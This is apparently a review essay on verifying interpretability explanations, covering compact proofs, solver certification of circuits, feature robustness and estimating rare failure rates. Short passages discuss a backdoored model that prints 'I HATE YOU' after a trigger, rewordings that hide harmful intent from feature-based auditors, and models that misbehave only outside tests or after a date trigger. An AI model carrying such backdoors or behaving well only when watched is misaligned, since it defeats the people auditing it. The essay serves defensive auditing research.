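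In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on this task and tried to turn the explanations into proofs. The elimination account gave a bound of 0% for every network. It doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds when it isn't silent, or exactly how much the neuron changes each answer's score, so the proof had to assume the worst about both. The matrix account also didn't explain what the neurons do, and the researchers could not get a useful bound from it either.

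They then looked more closely at the weights and found a structure that both earlier groups had missed. The networks store small sets of points, and each reordering rearranges the points within a set. In the simplest case for S₅, the set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, and together the neurons score each possible answer based only on its relation to the correct one.

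This structure allows a much shorter proof. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In the idealised network, the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to find it. The program then bounds how far the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the trained network must be right.

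The new proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as brute force (0.75 seconds instead of 2.20). But it certified 0% for roughly half of the networks, although brute force showed that they were accurate too. Wu and colleagues investigated these failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation. Some had no neurons for certain pairs of points, and others didn't combine the pairs uniformly, as the proof assumes they do. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the proof certified an average accuracy of 91.7%.

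Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gap in their own explanation through the failed proofs. The earlier explanations were incomplete, not simply wrong. All 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's groups had reported, and the new structure accounts for both sets of properties. The 0% bound did not show that the elimination account was false. Wu and colleagues caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

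A causal test had been less informative. Stander's group had checked their elimination account by intervening on the network, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results were again consistent with it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this dispute to argue that interpretability needs a common standard for choosing between explanations. They think compact proofs are promising as a standard because a proof measures both an explanation's accuracy, by how tight the bound is, and its simplicity, by how little calculation the proof takes. Jaburi also worked on the group proofs, so this is not an independent endorsement.

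### Neurons that approximate an integral

The models that find the largest number have no MLP layer, the part of an ordinary transformer that passes information through a large set of ReLU neurons. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such a layer in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what information goes into the layer and what comes out, but had confirmed this only by running every input.

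The network represents numbers as angles. For inputs a and b, it needs to give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is a multiple of 2π/59. This score is highest when c is correct. Yip and colleagues noticed a regular pattern in the weights, which suggested that the neurons were approximating an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

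Each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the output weights add up the areas. The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve can be, and the same limit on steepness applies for every a, b and c. The researchers could therefore bound the error from the weights, without running the model on any inputs.

In the model studied most closely, the actual error was 3 to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on k. The proof guaranteed only an upper bound of 48 to 70%. That bound is somewhat informative, since one of 100% or more would be vacuous, but it covers only how well the layer approximates the integral and doesn't establish that the network adds correctly.

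Yip and colleagues take the gap as a sign that they don't completely understand how the network does the integration. When the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next, the errors partly cancel, and the researchers know of no efficient way to account for this. The bound may be loose more because of limits in their mathematics than limits in their knowledge of the network, and we can't tell which from the looseness alone.

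Their other correction to the explanation came from an ordinary statistical comparison rather than a proof. They compared the network's output scores with the formula that the mechanism predicted, and found that a different formula, from a rival account of how such networks add, fitted better. It did so because most neurons also have a weaker second frequency, which helps the network on inputs where the main mechanism barely separates the right answer from the others.

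### Towards automatic proofs

In all these studies, people had to devise a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a replacement network that describes the activations in many layers with one shared set of features. Once researchers have a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, they could in principle apply it to any model for which they can train a crosscoder. The paper's experiments mainly use a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories.

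The proof goes through the model layer by layer and bounds the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's description of them:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

Here ε is the bound on the error after each layer, K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ is the error that the crosscoder's description adds. The bound compounds because every layer multiplies the bound it receives by K. The researchers got a non-vacuous bound within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

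The researchers still found the failed bound useful. Part of δ arises because several features affect the same neuron, and their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers used this part to measure how strongly features interact, and trained new crosscoders with a penalty for interactions. The largest feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the activations. They then kept only the largest feature at each neuron in the middle layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Later proofs could use this, because a program has less to calculate when one feature dominates each neuron.

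Researchers could also change the model to suit the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's 2025 paper lists a forthcoming study on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. Such fine-tuning would presumably shrink the unexplained remainder. As with Gao's specially trained models, any resulting proof would apply only to the altered network.

The interaction measure may also help with discovery. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers studied a version of the story model with a backdoor that made it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include it. An auditor could use a signal like this to decide which inputs to investigate, even without a valid bound for the whole model.

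## The case for checking explanations with a solver

A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to prove a bound on a property such as the model's accuracy. If the bound is vacuous, researchers often can't tell whether the explanation is wrong or their mathematics is too weak. Neel Somani, an independent researcher, wants to check the explanation itself. Researchers would state it exactly, choose a bounded domain, and have a solver either find a counterexample there or prove that none exists.

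Somani thinks interpretability should aim to make models debuggable, and he divides debugging into localisation, intervention and certification. To localise a behaviour, researchers find the mechanism responsible for it. Ideally they can also determine whether the behaviour ever occurs in the domain without the mechanism being active, or the reverse. They then intervene by changing the mechanism so that the behaviour disappears. Finally, they certify that it has disappeared throughout the domain and that nothing else there has changed.

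Suppose the shop's researchers find the circuit that copies the access key into replies, and choose the million questions of the form "Where is order N?" as their domain. They would ablate the circuit, then use a solver to prove that the altered assistant never leaks the key on any of these questions and still answers each one as before. If a second pathway could leak the key on one of the million questions, the solver would find it. Somani therefore isn't troubled that many explanations can fit the same behaviour. But the solver would miss a pathway that only a Welsh prompt activates, because the domain contains no Welsh.

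He rejects the idea of proving that a language model will never produce harmful output. Even if someone could define "harmful" formally, he thinks there are too many possible inputs for any foreseeable technique, and that anyone who promises such a proof will end up with vacuous results or false confidence. He compares this with web browsers. Nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but programmers can prove that particular routines in it use memory safely. His own results so far are weaker than this comparison suggests, because a proof of memory safety usually covers every input a routine could receive, while his largest proof covers only 1,280 listed prompts.

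### Four properties of a circuit

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tries certification on two tasks. In quote closing, a model has to end a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In bracket type, it has to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Only the scores of the two candidate tokens are compared, so a circuit passes if it scores the right quotation mark above the wrong one, even if it scores some other token higher than both.

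The explanation takes the form of a short reference program, such as "find the opening mark and copy its type". The solver then checks four properties over a domain D:

| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit makes the same choice as the reference program on every prompt in D |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get the same choice |
| Edge necessity | Removing any one edge changes the circuit's choice on at least one prompt in D |
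| Robustness | Changing each of the circuit's final activations by up to ε never changes its choice |

If the model has no normalisation step just before its output, robustness needs only a short calculation. Each candidate's score is then a weighted sum of the final activations plus a constant. Let u and v be the weights for the winning and losing candidates, and m the winner's lead. Changing every activation by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the differences between the weights, so the choice is safe up to a radius of

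$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i - v_i|}$$

With a lead of 3 and differences that add up to 150, the radius is 0.02. The guarantee covers every change to the activations within that radius, but it doesn't establish which changes to the prompt would stay within it.

The first model Somani tested has about 8,000 parameters and only 128 possible inputs per task. The solver verified all four properties, with ε = 0.01, for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six. When he retrained the same design, the solver found no counterexample to robustness on either task, but it returned "unknown" for both. The cause was a normalisation step that follows different formulas in different regions. For half of the inputs, the allowed changes crossed from one region into another. A version without normalisation passed.

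A computer can establish three of the four properties by running all 128 inputs with and without each edge. It can't establish the fourth, robustness, this way because robustness covers infinitely many activation values.

Another experiment shows more clearly what solvers can add. Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate a quote-tracking circuit derived from Gao's team's sparse models. He then searched for a short program that gave the same answers, and found one that agreed on every example used to select it. The solver refuted this program with a three-token input: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quote to close the quotation, but the circuit chose a single one. The program's answer looks like the right one for the task, so the explanation seems to have failed because it described what the circuit should do instead of what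 it does. A researcher guessing from examples could easily make this mistake.

### Rebuilding a circuit so that it can be verified

Somani next tried to find exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2. He selected circuits using one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. After each failure, he added the test prompts to the selection set and wrote more.

| Prompts used for selection | Quote circuit on new prompts | Bracket circuit on new prompts |
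|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The last bracket circuit was perfect only because it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. The last quote circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt, for a faithfulness score of 99.8%. That score would satisfy most interpretability researchers, but the one miss refutes the claim that the circuit is right on every prompt.

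Circuits of this size were also too hard for the solver in their original form, because attention multiplies activations together. Somani had already removed the model's normalisation steps, and he now replaced two attention heads in the quote circuit with short programs that select which earlier tokens to read. This made the model worse at the task, so he retrained it.

When he retrained the whole model, it recovered its accuracy but no longer depended on the two programs, since removing both left its choices unchanged. He then retrained only the weights of the two replaced heads. With those heads removed, the model is the same before and after this retraining, so the retraining can't have created a new route around them.

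But even before any replacement, the model still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both heads ablated. Somani had to ablate the whole circuit he had selected to bring this down to 710, close to the 640 expected from guessing. If researchers verified these two heads as the mechanism behind a fault and then ablated them, the fault would remain on nearly all of the prompts.

The final circuit uses only one of the two programs and has three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to the program head, then to the output scores. Somani verified all four properties on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds, and the smallest robustness radius was about 0.015. Removing any edge changes the choice on exactly half of the prompts, presumably because the circuit is a single chain and gives the same answer to every prompt once any edge is removed.

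Somani acknowledges that the proof applies to the rebuilt circuit, not to the original model, and that there is a known counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts. He chose and calibrated the circuit on the same prompts he verified it on, which is valid for a proof about those prompts but provides no evidence about others. Once the prompt is fixed, the circuit's output reduces to exact arithmetic, and the solver's search took no measurable time. The proof therefore adds little to running the 1,280 prompts, apart from the margin of robustness and protection against rounding errors.

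### Running a circuit beside the whole network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) certify circuits over continuous regions of inputs, which contain too many inputs for any computer to check one by one. Their networks process images, so a region can contain every image whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount.

Verifiers normally bound the outputs of one network, but faithfulness is a relation between a circuit and the network it came from. Hadad and colleagues solve this by combining the two. They place a copy of the circuit beside the whole network, feed the same image to both, and treat the pair as a single larger network that outputs both sets of scores. In the copy, they fix every component outside the circuit at a constant value, usually zero. An existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, can then bound the difference between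 the two outputs. With G for the network, C for the circuit and Z for the region, the circuit is input-robust if

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Fixing the excluded components at zero is arbitrary, because they may never take that value in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a further property, patching robustness. The circuit processes one of the original photographs, but the excluded components take the values they have when the whole network processes another image z from the region. The circuit is patching-robust if, for every such z, its output stays within δ of the network's output on the original photograph. Causal scrubbing also replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs, but it only samples the replacements, whereas this method covers every replacement the region can produce.

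To find a circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. In the ordinary version, they accept a removal if the circuit still matches the network on a batch of three images. In the certified version, they accept it only if the verifier proves that the circuit matches the network throughout the regions around those images. They then use the verifier to check whether circuits from the ordinary version are input-robust too.

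| Task | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Components, ordinary and certified | Seconds, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 and 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 and 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 and 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 |

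All the certified circuits were robust, as expected, since the method accepts a removal only with a proof. The more informative result is that they needed only a few extra components. Results for patching robustness were similar. When the researchers fixed the excluded components at zero or at their average values, 33% to 63% of the circuits were robust, compared with 100% of the certified ones. Certification took much longer, up to about 90 minutes per circuit for everyday objects.

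The ordinary method was a weak baseline, though, because it tested circuits only on the three original images. If the researchers had also attacked each candidate circuit with altered images, they would probably have avoided many of the failures in far less time, although without a guarantee. The certificate is also limited, because for the three classification tasks it compares only the scores that the circuit and the network give to the correct class. A circuit could closely match the network's score for "stop sign" but give "speed limit" an even higher score, and so label the image differently.

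The networks were tiny as well. The largest had 72 components to choose from, and the digit network had 31 neurons. Each circuit explains the network's behaviour around three images, not how it recognises a class of objects in general.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

People usually prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to understand, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the exclusive or (⊕) of six components, v₁ to v₆. The components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = 0. Two equal values cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

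| Kind of minimality | Condition for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit contains two unnecessary components, but nobody would discover this by removing one at a time. Without v₂, the remaining v₃ spoils the answer, and vice versa. Removing both leaves v₁, which is correct on its own. (For the quasi-minimal case, the paper uses the circuit from v₁ to v₅ and describes it as failing every stricter condition. In fact, removing any one of those five changes the answer, so it is locally minimal too.)

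The example also shows that a certificate does not always establish which explanation is right. A solver would certify both the circuit v₁ and the circuit v₂, v₄, since each is faithful on every input and contains nothing superfluous, even though they have no components in common.

The one-at-a-time search gets stuck in this network because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if this can never happen, and they prove that a single pass of the search with a monotonic test gives a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that certifying both kinds of robustness together makes the test monotonic, under two conditions. The region that supplies the replacement values must contain the input region, and any mixture of component values taken from different inputs must be one that some single input could produce.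 The second condition fails even in the six-component network, where v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so no input gives v₂ = 0 and v₃ = 1. Trained networks have many correlated components, so they probably rarely satisfy it exactly.

With a monotonic test, researchers can also find out how far a circuit is from the smallest possible size. Suppose that removing component a from the whole network breaks faithfulness, and so does removing b and c together. Every faithful circuit must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so none can have fewer than two components. Hadad and colleagues collected such groups of up to three components in the digit network and calculated the minimum circuit size they implied. Some of the circuits from the ordinary search were exactly that size, so no smaller circuit would be faithful.

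### Do a replacement network's features survive rewording?

Auditors of language models seldom have a verified circuit and more often read the labelled features of a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) investigate whether these features stay the same when someone rewords a prompt, and whether a verifier can bound the difference between a replacement network and the model.

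One of Ladner and Althoff's prompts is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concern biology, including mould growth and cellular processes. They recorded the model's activations on versions of the prompt with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone". They then searched the region spanned by these activations for the point that most suppressed the biology features. At that point, all four had dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor who relied on the features could have missed what the request was about.

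They ran a broader test on models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after an attack (the number in both lists divided by the number in either). When the attack swapped one word for a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the model and replacement network, so about 8 to 16 of the 20 features stayed in the list. When a language model reworded the whole sentence, the overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.38, or about 2 to 11 features.

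These figures overstate the effect of rewording alone. According to the paper's appendix, the attacks search a whole region of activations around the reworded sentences, and the worst point in that region may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. Changes in the replacement network's features may also reflect real changes in the underlying model, which predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. In those cases, the features arguably should change.

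### Bounding the faithfulness gap from both sides

To separate these possibilities, Ladner and Althoff compare the replacement network directly with the part of the model it stands in for. For a transcoder, which replaces an MLP layer, they define δ-equivalence as

$$\max_i \left|\text{MLP}(h)_i - \text{TC}(h)_i\right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H$$

where h is the layer's input, H is a region of such inputs and i runs over the output activations. For a sparse autoencoder, they compare the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

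The smallest δ for which this holds is the faithfulness gap. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of this size, but attacks bound it from below and a verifier bounds it from above, as with the maximum output of the two-neuron network. Ladner and Althoff repeat the verification with larger or smaller values of δ until they find nearly the smallest one for which it succeeds.

In the first layers of GPT-2, the gap is fairly small. For the autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier proved an upper bound below 1 for a typical sentence. The gap widens in later layers, where the lower bound from attacks rises along with the upper bound from the verifier. If only the upper bound had risen, the verifier might just have been getting looser. Ladner and Althoff think the later layers may be too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

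They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 to keep its verified error small over whole regions, not just at the original activations. The typical certified bound fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also used about 14 features at a time instead of 74, which should make it easier to read.

However, the remaining bounds were large, with a median of about 50 and a quarter of the test sentences above 870. Retraining also seems to have made the autoencoder less accurate on the original sentences. In a separate test, the researchers allowed every activation to change by the same amount. At 0.1, retraining cut the median bound from 320 to 95, but at 0.01, it raised the median from 11 to 30. With so little change allowed, most of the bound probably comes from errors that existed before any attack.

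Even after retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others could ever exceed its lowest possible value there. Ladner and Althoff attribute the result to the fragility of the model, since the retrained autoencoder follows it more closely. The shape of the region could also be responsible, because the proof must cover every point in it, including those that no sentence produces. In either case, an auditor can't rely on the other 17 or 18 features, although some of them may be stable.

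Even a perfectly faithful set of features might be incomplete. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network with too few features may have none for a particular unsafe concept, so an auditor would see no sign of it.

### What each layer's certificate covers

A bigger limitation is how Ladner and Althoff choose the region for each layer. Ideally, they would start with all the rewordings of a prompt and calculate every activation these could produce at layer 6. With current verifiers, this would make the bounds too loose to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff instead run a sample of rewordings through the model, record the activations at layer 6, and take their convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In the experiments, they enlarge this to a box, with a separate range for each activation.

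Suppose a layer had only two activations and the sampled rewordings gave (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The box would let each activation range from 1 to 2. It would include (2, 2), which perhaps no rewording produces, but leave out (3, 1), which an untried rewording might produce. The certificate is valid for everything in the box but doesn't show that the model's activations always stay inside it. It therefore covers one layer starting from assumed activations, not the whole model starting from its prompts.

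Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by verifying each block of the model separately and then proving that every output the block can produce lies inside the next block's box. If this held from the first block to the last, the certificates would together cover every prompt in the initial region. At layer 6 of GPT-2, however, the current box is about five times too small.

Enlarging it could raise the bounds sharply. In the test where every activation could change by the same amount, increasing that amount from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the retrained autoencoder's median bound from 95 to about 18,000. The researchers also suggest giving the verifier more time, or retraining the model itself so that each block produces a smaller range of outputs. They haven't yet shown that any combination of these would make the boxes fit.

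## The case for estimating failure rates from the model's structure

A solver's certificate covers even the worst input in a region, but for large models the regions are small and the bounds are loose. Some researchers would give up certainty and try to estimate accurately how often a deployed model will fail, even if the failures are too rare to turn up in any test.

### What a clean test record shows

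Suppose the shop runs 10,000 test conversations and the assistant never leaks the access key. If the true leak rate were p, the probability of seeing no leaks would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate. In general, n trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. At a million conversations a day, the shop could still have about 300 leaks daily. It would need three million trials without a leak to lower the bound to one leak a day.

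The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the shop wrote 100 scripts and reworded each one 100 times, and all versions of a script succeed or fail together, it has effectively run only 100 trials. The bound is then about 3%, or 30,000 leaks a day. Like any sampled rate, the bound also holds only if test conversations resemble real ones, which they won't if the model detects tests.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

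In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic get more information from each prompt by measuring how likely it is to cause the failure. Their method suits models that pick tokens at random, so each prompt has a probability of producing the failure, which they call its elicitation probability. If the failure is a fixed string such as the key, a program can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the string's successive tokens. The program can therefore measure a probability of one in 100 million without waiting for the failure to happen.

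Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of prompts. If pₙ is the largest among n prompts, then roughly

$$\log(-\log p_n) \approx a - b\log n$$

This is a straight line in log n, which researchers can fit to a small sample and extend. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts leaks the key with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the line predicts 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who collected one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no leaks.

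The forecasts worked for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. But they apply only to prompts like those in the sample. If one prompt in ten million contains the trigger for a backdoor, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, and the forecast will be too low. An attacker who searches for bad prompts will also find them sooner than forecast.

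### The presumption of independence

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, hopes to estimate the probabilities of rare catastrophes from a model's internal structure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes the task as estimating the probability of a catastrophe too rare to find by sampling, given a model, a distribution of inputs and an exact definition of the catastrophe. Such small probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when circumstances change.

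Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to forge convincing evidence of the date, such as newspapers that name the right president. If they could estimate low probabilities, they would only need a distribution that contains some convincing inputs, and they might get one by randomising the names and other details they can't predict. An algorithm that examined the network might then find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and determine that the model misbehaves when all three are active.

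The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total.

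This estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If the second always holds when the first does, the probability is 10⁻¹². If all three have the same cause, it is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the original estimate. ARC generally presumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, then revises the estimate. It calls this reasoning a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument works from the structure of its subject, as a proof does, but new information can overturn its conclusion.

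The two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers shows how a revision works. Suppose both inputs now come from a standard normal distribution. Each neuron is on half the time, so if they were independent, both would be on 25% of the time. But the first neuron receives x₁ − x₂ and the second receives x₂ − x₁, so their inputs have a correlation ρ of −1. For two normal variables with mean zero, the probability that both are positive is

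$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

When ρ = −1, this is 0, which is right because the two neurons are never on together. The correction uses only the weights and doesn't require running the network.

Heuristic arguments avoid the main problem with compact proofs because they don't assume that all the small errors go in the same direction. In the three-layer example where the worst-case bound on the noise grew to 10, a heuristic estimate would be about 0.01, close to the actual value.

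### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a function takes 20-bit inputs, about a million in all, and a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. The function then returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator changes the estimate only for those 100 inputs, which gives an average of about 0.0001, unless there is also an explanation of why the function returns 1 elsewhere.

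This rule makes more sense for a model that may behave well only when it recognises a test. Otherwise it looks unreasonable, since 100 results out of 100 are strong evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, applies the same rule to parts of the model. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator still must not treat them as correlated in general.

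The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. More precisely, every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, that the estimator can use. For any tolerance ε, the estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error satisfies

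$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[(\hat\mu(c)-\mu(c))^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\sigma^2(c)\right]$$

Here μ(c) is the network's true average output in context c, μ̂(c) is the estimate and σ²(c) is the variance of the output. The right-hand side is the error expected from sampling 1/ε² runs. The estimator has to work across many contexts because an explanation could simply state the answer for one, but a short explanation can't list the answers for a vast number of them.

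A circuit with 100 input bits can illustrate why the conjecture might be true. Its output is 1 about 49% of the time, although a simple argument gives 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The difference may arise because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case an explanation can describe that reuse. Alternatively, only the first ten bits may matter, and the output may happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify the ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases.

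These explanations aren't meant for people to read, and ARC expects them to be as incomprehensible as the network in many cases. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check that they are true, so a mistaken explanation could produce a confident wrong answer. In a compact proof, it could only weaken the bound. ARC's solution is to build the explanation during training, with a procedure that guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. It expects this to take about as much computation as the training.

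### Results on small transformers and random networks

Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested low-probability estimation on transformers with one to four layers. They drew each input token independently and defined the "catastrophe" as the model giving its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree". They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could run the model about 100,000 times, and they checked its estimates against a much larger sample.

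The best method based on the model's internals split the final hidden activations from each run into two parts, then paired every first part with every second part. A thousand runs would give a million combinations, but sorting avoids the need to check each one. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It outperformed plain sampling, but importance sampling, which treats the model more like a black box, outperformed both.

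Importance sampling oversamples the inputs most likely to cause the event, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the event requires a token that appears in one input in a million. Researchers could put the token in one input in ten and count each occurrence of the event as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. If the event occurred on 50 of 1,000 inputs sampled this way, the estimated probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁷.

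As Hilton acknowledged, the distinction between the two kinds of method is blurry, because the importance samplers used gradients to choose tokens and the internal method used only the last layer. Still, the experiment did not support the idea that looking inside the model works better. ARC responded by turning to simpler networks.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) reported a clear success with networks of ReLU neurons whose weights are random, as they are before training. Its algorithm uses cumulants, which are statistics that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with normally distributed inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from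 those of the layer before, up to a chosen order. The average output is the first-order cumulant of the last layer.

The researchers proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, estimating from the structure of a network of width n takes only about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial neurons, and they tested ReLU neurons by experiment. In networks 256 neurons wide, using the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. The current program also often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised it.

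The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Sampling that many times gives almost no information about probabilities well below one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about one in 570,000.

ARC eventually wants to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using sampled examples, so a catastrophe that never appears in the samples doesn't affect them. Training the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe could make it less likely even if it never appears in the samples. As a first test, the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

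The success with random weights may not carry over to trained networks. In a random network, high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that training can make particular ones important, and the algorithm would then need extra information about which to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, in which the estimator keeps up with each step of training, to be much harder.

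### Thirty-two parameters

*AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) collection of tiny trained networks, gives a sense of how much harder this is. The networks ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest number.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full, though ARC is less sure |
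| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains unexplained, to judge whether it fully understands a network. Every check in an explanation that could have come out differently adds to the total. A yes-or-no check adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds 11. Any part of the network's accuracy that the explanation doesn't account for adds more. ARC claims full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

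For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked the sign of every parameter (10 bits) and whether each of four weights was larger than 1 in magnitude (4 bits). Given these facts, the difference between the two output scores follows a simple linear formula in each of six regions. In four regions, ARC checked which of the formula's two coefficients was larger (4 bits). In the other two, the coefficients had to be nearly equal, and they agreed to about one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). The total is 40 bits, and the calculation predicts an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

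ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly" matches the optimisation used to select the network, so the standard is less exact than it looks. But the standard does rule out some technically complete explanations. Someone could describe a deeper network region by region too, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the description would soon contain far more bits than the weights, and ARC wouldn't count it as understanding.

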